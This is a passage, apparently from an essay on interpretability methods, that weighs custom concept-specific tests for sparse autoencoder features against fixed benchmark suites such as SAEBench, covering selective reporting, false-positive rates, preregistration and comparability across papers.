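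One response is to design a test for each claim. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They match features to human-annotated concepts, then change the relevant attribute and check whether the matched feature responds. They found that a larger dictionary can reduce this agreement, whereas automated interpretability scores in SAEBench generally rise with dictionary size. The studies use different kinds of models, so these results don't contradict each other, but a claim that a feature follows a particular concept needs the more specific test.

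Defenders of fixed suites can reply that custom tests make selective reporting easier. A researcher who designs the test can choose the concept, layer, threshold and examples, perhaps after seeing some results. If a feature has no connection to its label and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. A reader who sees only a successful test can't tell that the others were run, but can notice when a score is missing from a fixed suite.

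This is a good argument for fixing a test before running it, but the test can differ between papers. Researchers can write down the concept, the comparison and the passing score in advance, and report the result whatever it is. A fixed suite alone doesn't remove the problem, because SCR and TPP each produce a separate score for each number of ablated features tested, and an author can still choose which score to put in the main figure.

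Adding tests to the suite makes it harder to optimise for a few known cases and can also reduce noise. For example, single-feature scores varied far less with the 113 datasets in sae-probes than with the original five. But new tests also make comparison with older SAEs harder, because those SAEs have no score on a new test until someone runs it on them.
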